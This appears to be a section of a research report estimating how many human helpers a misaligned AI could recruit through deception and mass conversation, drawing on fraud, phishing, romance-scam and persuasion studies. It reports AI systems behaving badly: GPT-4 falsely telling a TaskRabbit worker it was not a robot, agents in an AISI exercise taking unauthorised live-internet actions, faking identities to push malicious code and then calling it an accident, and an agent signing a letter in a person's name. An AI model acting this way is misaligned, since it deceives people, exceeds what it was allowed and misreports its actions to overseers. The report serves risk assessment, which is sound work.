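A recruiter can lie about the purpose of a task, who is asking, or the relationship between recruiter and helper, and each lie removes a different reason to refuse.

A lie about a task's purpose removes moral objections and the fear of prison, since someone who thinks a parcel contains spare parts has no reason to feel guilty or afraid about delivering it. This is the lie that produces unwitting helpers, but it only works for tasks that an honest client could plausibly want done.

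Lying about who is asking removes hostility to the recruiter. An Israeli who would never work for Iran might work for what they think is a market research firm, and a person who would not take orders from an AI might take them from what they think is a human manager. The helper can still fully understand the task, and may even know that it is illegal.

A lie about the relationship creates the personal tie that mattered so much in Lofland and Stark's study of conversion. People do things for a friend or partner, even odd things, that they would refuse to do for a stranger. Someone who sends money to a fictitious fiancé is a sympathetic helper, because they like the person they think they are helping.

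### Deceived helpers in criminal cases

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. DW reported that the women, Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong, said they had been paid to take part in what they thought was a television prank. If so, the organisers had lied to them about the purpose and who was asking.

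No court decided whether the women were telling the truth. Malaysian prosecutors charged both with murder, then dropped the case against Aisyah in 2019. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* reports that they gave no reason and that her release was not an acquittal. The evidence against Huong was stronger because cameras had filmed her washing her hands after the attack. She accepted a lesser charge of causing injury, and TIME reported her release that May, a little over two years after the killing. Four North Korean suspects had left the country within hours of the attack. The prank story may well be true, but the main evidence for it comes from two people who were on trial for murder.

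Money mules are far more common. They let stolen money pass through their bank accounts, often after answering what looks like a job advertisement or a message from a new partner. The FBI divides them into people who don't know they are helping criminals, people who ignore obvious warning signs, and people who know. Banks see only the transfers, so they can't easily tell which kind a customer is. In a campaign in late 2021, American agencies acted against about 4,750 mules, mostly by sending warning letters instead of bringing charges. Anyone who carries on after receiving a letter will find it hard to claim ignorance.

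Mules provide a rough population rate. British banks reported about 37,000 accounts with signs of muling to the fraud-prevention body Cifas in 2023. With some 54 million adults in Britain, that is:

37,000 ÷ 54 million ≈ 690 per million adults in a year

The figure includes people who knew what they were doing and leaves out mules the banks missed. Even so, it is well above the range for visibly criminal tasks and below the range for legal errands, roughly as expected for a crime that many people mistake for a job.

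The Americans who hosted equipment for North Korean remote workers were deceived less, if at all. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops at her home so the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen American identities (WYSU, 2025) and placed workers at 309 companies (The Record, *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*). Chapman charged $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025). Investigators who searched her house found each laptop labeled with the company's name and the stolen identity. She pleaded guilty to fraud, money laundering and identity theft, so she knew the workers were not who they claimed to be, but the plea does not establish when she learned they were North Korean.

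Other hosts may have known less about the client. Three men who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had lent their identities to workers they knew were abroad, according to the Justice Department. One, a serving soldier, earned more than $50,000, and the other two earned less than $5,000 each. All three knew they were deceiving employers, so if they were deceived themselves, it was about whom they were helping.

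Cases like these probably understate how often deception succeeds completely. Prosecutors have little reason to charge a helper who plainly knew nothing, so court records mostly contain people who knew, suspected, or could not prove that they didn't.

### How often people respond to fraud

Phishing is the best-measured form of deception by message. The sender impersonates someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Researchers can count the recipients, so the response rate has a clear denominator, which most figures for extremist recruitment lack.

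*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI-personalised messages with other kinds. The researchers e-mailed 7,741 people as part of a university's security training, sending some a generic message and others one based on public information about them. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 101 volunteers.

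| Study | Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person or an AI | 3.9% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by an AI | 10.0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by a person | 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Control | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised by an AI | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised by human experts | 54% |
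| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised by an AI with human help | 56% |

The two studies differ on whether AI has caught up with people. In the university study, human writers did more than twice as well as the AI. Only 100 people received the human-personalised messages, according to the training company Phishing Tackle, so the true rate could be from about 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the AI's 10. However, Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own computers and describe the AI's result as a conservative lower bound. Heiding and colleagues found no difference between AI and experts, but with about 25 people in each group they could have missed a large one. It seems safest to assume that current AI systems can write about as well as a competent human fraudster. Their clearer advantage is price, since each personalised message in the university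 study cost about three cents.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the audience. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers clicked on the control message three times as often as the university's employees clicked on a generic one. An assessor who wants a rate for the public should give more weight to the university study, because the people in it were reading their ordinary e-mail. Rates based on laboratory ratings are even weaker evidence. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how convincing they found AI-written messages and what they would do, and warns that responses in its setting may not predict what people do with their real inboxes.

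### Why a click is not a completed task

A 10 percent click rate, or 100,000 per million, is about 2,500 times the headline rate for Islamic State, but the comparison is meaningless because a click takes a second and commits nobody to anything. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that modern security software frequently stops an attack after the click, so a click often achieves nothing for the attacker either.

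How many people continue depends on the next step, and most do if it is quick. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent eight simulated phishing messages to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. About a third of the employees clicked at least once, and about a quarter did something dangerous, such as entering a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test on roughly 9,000 university employees. Some received AI-written messages that appeared to come from inside the university, and about 10 percent of them entered their login details.

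Hardly anyone continues if the next step costs money. For the 2008 study *Spamalytics*, Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a criminal network and tracked almost 350 million advertisements for a fake online pharmacy. They recorded 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something, or one attempt for every 376 visits.

Applying both patterns to the 10 percent who click gives a very wide range:

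0.10 × (28 ÷ 10,522) × 1,000,000 ≈ 270 per million, up to 0.10 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 80,000 per million

Running an errand takes more effort than typing a password, but it pays the helper instead of charging them. The rate for errands should therefore fall between these extremes, and the range of 2,400 to 8,100 per million for legal errands does. That range is a better starting point for estimating unwitting help than any click rate, because it comes from people applying for actual jobs.

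### Lies about a relationship

In a romance scam, a fraudster spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or partner before asking for money. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run such scams on an industrial scale, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these operations. In the division whose staffing they could map, 87 percent of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, which is almost entirely text conversation.

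Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do that work. They told 22 participants that each would spend a week chatting with two people, but one was an AI imitating a human. The participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the human's. With 22 participants, that is a difference of about six people. The participants had also agreed to a week of conversation, which most people who receive a message from a stranger would not do. The result is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but the percentages can't be applied to the public.

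Reported losses are more useful for that. The US Federal Trade Commission received about 64,000 reports of romance scams in 2023, about 240 for every million adults. But Keith Anderson, an economist at the commission, found that under 5 percent of victims of common consumer frauds had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. If the same is true of romance scams, the real rate is about 5,000 per million a year. This estimate is rough, because romance scam victims may complain more often than other victims if they lose more money, or less often if they are more ashamed. It also covers the victims of a whole criminal industry, so one AI would need to operate on a similar scale to match it.

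### What AI systems have done

The best-known case of an AI lying to a hired worker appears in OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4. Before the model's release, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get help from people. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and that it had a visual impairment, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

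The model was less independent than this sounds. The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions on the site themselves, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out soon afterwards. The episode also involved only one worker and a task of a few minutes. Still, it illustrates how little a worker may check, since this one asked the right question but accepted the first answer.

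A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

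In the worst of these runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that another user publicly identified the malware and that the agent then claimed to have included it by accident. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

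AISI's set-up made this behaviour more likely. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and a mistake in some of the prompts made the task appear impossible within the rules. The agents had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

It is also uncertain whether the agent understood that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that a model from another company, OpenAI, also attempted unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often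 than its predecessors, although no real people were involved.

Experts disagree about how alarming the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mitchell blames the set-up: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because several developers' agents have behaved in similar ways despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Either way, an AI with no plan to recruit anyone lied to people because lying seemed useful for its task. A misaligned AI would presumably be at least as willing to lie.

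The incident shows that the agents were willing to deceive people, but it doesn't provide a success rate. The agents approached few people, and someone who reviews code for a public project expects malicious submissions, so they have much more reason to be suspicious than a courier does.

### How lies fail

Fraud rates in the general population should not be used to estimate how many insiders an AI could deceive. Many lies fail as soon as somebody checks them, but a fraudster can ignore anyone who hesitates and move on to the next person, so the victims counted in those rates are the people least inclined to check. An AI that needs one of the six engineers with access to a server room has only those six to try. They probably have training in spotting impostors and colleagues they can ask, and a failed attempt on one may alert the other five.

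Long tasks give a helper more chances to discover the lie. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 5 percent each week. After a year, about 7 percent of helpers (0.95⁵²) would still believe the lie. The real chance probably varies, since a helper who has believed a story for six months may be unusually trusting. But deception clearly suits short tasks, such as delivering a parcel, better than long ones, such as guarding a building.

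The task itself can also reveal the lie. Someone labeling dozens of laptops with other people's names will realize that this isn't ordinary office work, and from then on the lower acceptance rates for visibly criminal work apply.

A deceived helper who discovers the truth can become a witness, and a better one for the police than a committed recruit, because they owe the recruiter no loyalty and their best defence is to explain how they were tricked. Still, Anderson's finding suggests that few would come forward unprompted. If an AI ran 2,000 errands, 1 percent of the helpers saw through the story (an invented figure) and 5 percent of those complained, the expected number of complaints would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. Whether a complaint ended the plan would depend on how much the helper knew and whether anyone connected their errand with the other 1,999.

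An AI can also be tricked into revealing secrets. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an AI agent called Cass its own e-mail, social media accounts and payment card. Cass wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). But when Fry contacted Cass under a false name, it gave her its passwords, even though the team had told it not to share anything sensitive with that person. An investigator could try the same trick on an AI running a network of deceived helpers, though more capable systems may be harder to fool.

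### Learning that the other party is an AI

Even if the task is innocent, people may stop cooperating when they learn they are dealing with an AI. Xueming Luo and colleagues tested this in 2019 with more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company, who received a sales call from either a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, sales fell by about 80 percent. The drop was smaller when customers found out later in the call.

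Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found something similar that year in a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that posed as humans got more cooperation out of their partners than real humans did. They lost that advantage when the researchers told people that they were playing against a bot. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-written replies to people's personal problems made them feel more understood than human replies did, but the same replies worked less well when people believed an AI had written them. (A label seems to matter less for political arguments, where an AI can persuade people honestly.)

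These experiments probably understate the effect of discovering that a friend is an AI, because most of them told people the truth at the outset. Someone who learns this after confiding in the friend for months has also been betrayed. But the people who petitioned to keep GPT-4o were attached to it even though they had always known it was an AI, and a few deceived helpers might feel the same way and stay.

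Many helpers can also discover the deception at once. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months, some of them under invented life stories. The announcement exposed all the false accounts together, and users were furious. Similarly, if the news reported that an AI had been hiring people under a particular company's name, every helper who recognised the name would learn the truth on the same day. The calculation above assumes that helpers find out one by one, so it would then be far too optimistic for the AI.

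### How much to adjust for deception

For a short task that looks legal, a successful lie about its purpose raises the recruitment rate from 9–210 per million to 2,400–8,100 per million. This increase of 11 to 900 times is the largest correction so far. The true factor could be larger, because the lower range covers about two and a half years and the higher range covers a single offer. But the higher range applies only if the task doesn't reveal its real purpose. For work that should arouse suspicion, the example of British money mules suggests that several hundred per million is more realistic.

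If romance scams are a fair guide, a false relationship raises the estimate for sympathetic helpers from 25–150 per million to 240–5,000 per million a year. Much of the help would be money, which an AI could then use to pay other people.

The estimate of 8 to 12 committed recruits per million for a borrowed human cause shouldn't be raised to account for deception, because it is already based on the AI passing for a human member. It should be lowered to account for recruits who find out. If finding out drives away 80 percent of them, as it did with Luo and colleagues' customers, about 2 per million remain. Some of those who leave the AI would stay in the movement, but they would no longer be helping the AI. The rate for committed recruits to the AI's own cause doesn't change, because nobody can knowingly adopt an AI's cause while believing that the AI is human.

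| Kind of helper | Rate per million before this correction | Rate per million after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper, short task that looks legal | 9 to 210 (if the purpose were visible) | 2,400 to 8,100 for each offer |
| Unwitting or half-suspecting helper, task with warning signs | 9 to 210 | About 700 a year |
| Sympathetic helper, false relationship | 25 to 150 | 240 to 5,000 a year |
| Committed recruit to a borrowed cause | 8 to 12 | 2 to 12, depending on discovery |
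| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |

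## Correcting for personal conversation at scale

Conversation seems to recruit people much more effectively than propaganda. In Hamid and Ariza's data, nine times as many jihadist attackers had radicalised through online contact with other people as through propaganda alone. An AI could talk to millions of people at a time, whereas a human recruiter can talk to only a few. If the AI's conversations produced recruits at the same rate, this difference in scale would far outweigh the reductions made so far, so the estimate depends heavily on how the rate changes as the number of conversations grows.

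### The limit on human recruiters

Broadcasting propaganda took Islamic State little work, but talking to potential recruits individually took far more. J.M. Berger, who in 2015 monitored about 1,600 accounts belonging to supporters and the people they followed or talked to, reported that until mid-2014 supporters used bots and popular hashtags to put propaganda in front of people who had not looked for it. For individual conversations, small teams gave promising contacts almost constant attention, at any hour, and often four or five members talked to the same person. Berger found at least dozens of supporters doing this with Americans, and considerably more doing it with Europeans.

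These recruiters often posted 50 or 60 public messages a day. Suppose that a promising contact takes ten messages a day for three months (both figures are invented). A recruiter who sends 60 messages a day could then talk with six people at once, or 24 a year. Fifty such recruiters could talk with 1,200 people a year, or 300 if four recruiters share each contact. The busiest accounts posted more than 250 messages a day, and private messages would add to that, but the recruiters could still reach only hundreds or thousands of people this way. By comparison, about 50 million American adults had seen part of a beheading video.

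If one contact in 40 joins, the fifty recruiters get 30 recruits a year from their 1,200 contacts. An AI with the same success rate would get 250,000 recruits from ten million conversations, or about fifty times the number of Western adults who joined Islamic State in five years. That isn't believable, because the recruiters talked to people who looked promising or had written to them first, and ten million strangers would be very different from them.

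Berger's account also gives some reason to doubt that Islamic State was short of recruiters. If four or five of them could spend their time on one person, there presumably weren't many equally promising people waiting. Islamic State had too few recruiters to talk to its whole audience, but perhaps enough for the people who wanted to talk.

If an AI uses its capacity for more conversations to contact twice as many people, its exposure doubles, which should give it more recruits without changing the recruitment rate. The rate rises only if the AI talks to a larger share of the people it contacts, or if each conversation is more likely to recruit someone.

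### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of how well an AI can persuade people through conversation. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

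The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

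| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, and no individual human in those experiments reliably beat that. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This may have helped slightly, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

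The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a given time.

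No person types 294 words in under a second, and participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike. An AI posing as a person would therefore probably have to give up most of its advantage in each conversation. That would leave it as persuasive as a very good human persuader, though it could still be that persuasive with a million people at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more, nearly three times the increase. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. However, the canvassers were typing, and professional fundraisers may be more persuasive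 when they speak.

Per conversation, the AI outperformed the humans by a factor of 1.4 to 3, depending on who the humans were and what they were asking for. That advantage is tiny compared with the difference between 1,200 conversations and ten million.

### Reach, information and tailoring

Burtell and Woodside argued in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier". The phrase covers talking to more people, telling each of them more, and fitting the message to the individual. The evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

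Reach has the most room to grow. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. But it takes two to have a conversation, and most people don't want one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two:

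73 ÷ 8,253 ≈ 0.9 percent, or about 8,800 per million

Each conversation cost $2.64 in advertising, gift cards and computing. When the researchers offered no payment, it cost $3.68.

Political campaigns have had similar results by text message. Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that runs AI texting, said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. At those rates, contacting a million people would produce 5,000 to 20,000 long exchanges. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Santalucia sells the service and has reason to overstate its results, but his figures agree with the academic ones.

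Human campaigners can still match those totals with enough effort. The Working Families Party reported in its *WFP Memo* (2025) that canvassers and callers held more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations with voters before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election. The party believed that no other independent group supporting its candidate had held as many. In the 2026 race for the same court, a campaign group had an AI assistant text undecided voters and offer to answer questions, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The assistant could have handled far more conversations than it got, because the limit for an AI is how many people are willing to reply.

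The second ability, giving people more information, clearly helps change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a single 200-word message written by the same model. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, but its claims were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right under that instruction and 78 percent under others.

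Tailoring had much less effect. In the same study, models received information about the person they were talking to, in some cases including age, gender, party and the person's own explanation of their views. This added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, about 5 percent of the 9.4 points that a typical conversation produced. No method of tailoring added a full point.

A well-known smaller experiment suggests otherwise. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that its opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without them, it was not reliably better than a human. The 81 percent estimate has a wide margin of error, from 26 to 161 percent,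 and Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so their estimate deserves more weight for ordinary political arguments.

Both studies tested whether a stranger argues better after reading a short profile, which is only part of what a recruiter means by personal attention. Islamic State's recruiters answered at three in the morning and remembered what someone had told them the week before, which is closer to what people get from an AI companion. Tailoring could also help an AI choose whom to talk to, which might matter much more than tailoring its wording. If an AI could pick out a group in which predisposed people were ten times as common, it would need a tenth as many conversations to find each one.

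### From opinions to risky acts

Most research on AI persuasion measures people's stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured their actions. Of 14,779 British adults paid to take part, most spent about seven minutes talking with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing meant giving a name and e-mail address to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

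These are large effects for a few minutes of conversation, but they were less impressive when people had to give money or effort. People in the first experiment had a bonus of 50 pence to £4, and the conversation made them give 8 pence more of it on average. In a dull task where every click raised money for the organisation, they made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and even that result depended on one popular petition about child poverty.

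The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. The approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An approach that moved people from shared values towards explicit promises, much like the foot-in-the-door technique, raised signing by 20.6 points, which was about average.

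Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who already did. This may be the most useful result in the literature for estimating recruitment, because very large numbers of recruits would have to come from ordinary people. In these experiments, ordinary people changed their minds a little but supplied few of the extra signatures.

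No one has tested whether an AI can talk people into risking prison, and no ethics committee would allow the test. The nearest evidence concerns harmful beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that when people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI about it, their belief fell by about a fifth. In 2026 Costello's group reported that an AI was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about as at lowering it. A second, corrective conversation undid the new belief.

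An AI can probably spread a false and alarming idea if people will listen. But if the new believers committed crimes at the same rate as QAnon believers, convincing a million people would add only about two offenders.

Comparing an AI with human persuaders is a better way to estimate how many people it could recruit to commit crimes than extrapolating from petition signing. Extrapolating would add 20 percentage points to the share of people willing to risk prison, or 200,000 recruits per million, which is absurd. If an AI gets nearly three times as much money as a canvasser from the same kind of person, it might also recruit up to three times as many people as a human recruiter with the same kind of contact. That is still a guess, because the donors were giving away a few pence they had just received.

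### How long the effect lasts

Lasting persuasion matters mainly for committed recruits, who may have to stay loyal for a year or more. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of their change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that 57 percent of the effect of a conversation about immigration remained after five weeks. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello found had hardly faded after two months.

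The longest follow-up is less encouraging for a recruiter. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to AI systems, debaters and canvassers, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was a human or an AI. When the people from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

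All these results come from a single conversation or a few short ones, while an AI recruiter could talk to someone every day. Whether the effects would build up is unknown and difficult to test. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video could affect opinion for up to a week, but calculated that detecting a cumulative effect from several of them would take an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition can also backfire. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people saw repeated messages about climate change. Those who already trusted scientific authority became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found the messages exhausting and became less supportive.

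If that pattern holds for recruitment, daily contact would make people who already lean towards the recruiter lean further and drive away the rest. The Unification Church's workshops seem to have had much the same effect.

Participants in nearly all these experiments were also paid to talk. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and the median answer was 14 percent. Someone who chooses to exchange ten messages with a chatbot is paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end, so a conversation should keep more of its effect. But people who reply out of boredom, or to make fun of the bot, would be less persuadable than paid volunteers who had agreed to be polite.

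### Whether a tireless recruiter runs out of people

The argument for a large correction is that human recruiters missed most of the people they could have persuaded to join. A teenager in a small town with no radical network might never have met a recruiter, or might have written to one who was busy or didn't speak their language. An AI could find that teenager, talk with them in their language for as long as it took, and do the same for everyone in that position at once.

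This is a good argument that an AI would get more recruits, but the number of susceptible people sets a limit on how many more. Take a hypothetical region with ten million adults, of whom 0.01 percent, or 1,000, are predisposed. As in the earlier examples, 5 percent of predisposed people join after a conversation, and one in a million of everyone else. A human team has room for 500 conversations. Because people approach the team first, half of those 500 are predisposed, and the team gets:

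250 × 0.05 ≈ 12 recruits

An AI talks to all ten million adults and gets:

1,000 × 0.05 + 9,999,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 60 recruits

The AI has held 20,000 times as many conversations as the human team but has only about five times as many recruits. The human team had already talked to a quarter of the predisposed people, so reaching the rest could at most quadruple its number of recruits. The AI's other ten recruits come from people who were not predisposed. The AI's recruitment rate per conversation has fallen from one in 40 to about one in 170,000.

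The result would be very different if conversation worked on ordinary people. If one in 10,000 of them joined, the AI would get about 1,050 recruits, nearly all of them people a human recruiter wouldn't have bothered with. The petition experiments are evidence against this, and so is Islamic State's experience. Its supporters joined online discussion of the unrest in Ferguson and Baltimore to reach angry Americans who had no connection with the group, but Berger found little evidence that this worked.

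People also respond less as they get more unsolicited calls and messages. The response rate to the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 36 percent of the households it tried in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, and Pew suspected that the growth of automated calls was partly to blame. Today's reply rates for AI text messages were measured when few people had received one. If thousands of companies, campaigns and fraudsters send them, a misaligned AI will have to compete with them for people's time, and people may stop answering strangers altogether.

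Other AIs could also counter the recruiter's arguments. A person who is wavering can ask their own assistant whether a new friend's story makes sense, and Costello's results suggest that this might undo the recruiter's work. But this only helps if the person asks, and someone who has been told that outsiders won't understand may not. Even if both sides have AI, they may not be evenly matched, because only the recruiter chooses whom to approach and when.

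Finally, contacting more people means that more of them can report it. If one in 100,000 of the people contacted recognised the approach and told the authorities (an invented rate), the AI in the example above would be reported 100 times while recruiting 60 people. The human team would probably not be reported at all. A very large recruitment drive for a dangerous cause would be hard to keep secret, even though each conversation was private.

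### How much to adjust for conversation

The rate for legal errands shouldn't change. A worker who applies for a $25 job doesn't need persuading, and the 2,400 to 8,100 acceptances per million already come from a market where software posts some of the offers. Rates based on romance scams and on Iran's recruitment in Israel don't need raising either, because both already involve bulk contact followed by individual conversation.

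Sympathetic helpers are the group for whom conversation matters most. Suppose that an AI contacts a million people and that between 5,000 and 20,000 have a proper exchange with it, as Santalucia's figures imply. If the effect on signing petitions carries over in full, the number who do a small favour because of the conversation is:

5,000 × 0.128 = 640, up to 20,000 × 0.197 ≈ 3,900

If only 14 percent of the effect remains outside a paid study, the lower figure falls to about 90. These numbers are for respectable causes that already have many supporters. For a cause with hardly any supporters, such as an AI's own cause, the estimate should stay near the earlier range of 25 to 150.

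There is some historical evidence from France on how much personal contact can increase the number of committed recruits. France's rate was about 120 per million, three times the 39 per million that the same method gave for the West as a whole. Denser recruitment networks were probably one reason, but France also has more Muslims than most Western countries, so a factor of three is a generous estimate of the networks' effect. The effect of personal contact could still be larger, because even the French networks didn't reach everyone who might have joined. A correction of between one and three seems reasonable.

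One could multiply again by 2.7 for the AI's advantage over canvassers. The combined factor of about eight would raise the top of the range for an AI's own cause from 5 per million to 40, almost exactly Islamic State's rate. That is defensible as a worst case, but it shouldn't be part of the main estimate, because the canvassers and the AI were asking for pennies and the AI's advantage had disappeared within five months.

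| Kind of helper | Rate per million before this correction | Rate per million after it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic helper, no false relationship | 25 to 150 | 25 to 3,900, highest for popular causes |
| Committed recruit to a borrowed cause | 2 to 12 | 2 to 36 |
| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 15 |

### Extremists with AI recruiters

Extremists can use the same tools, which would change the recruitment rate that all these corrections start from. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, an analysis from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Yeo (2026) warns of "agentic proselytisers", AI agents that would find vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities and keep up a personal conversation with each. Yeo does not expect them to change how radicalisation works, but thinks they could remove much of the labour. Muhammad Wanndy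 Mohamed Jedi, one of Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia, built a following through informal personal contact on Facebook and Telegram, and few people could do what he did.

So far this is a forecast, and Yeo finds no evidence that any group has organised the use of chatbots for radicalisation. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after talking to chatbots at length, but the chatbots seem to have reinforced views the teenagers already held, much as in the Chail case.

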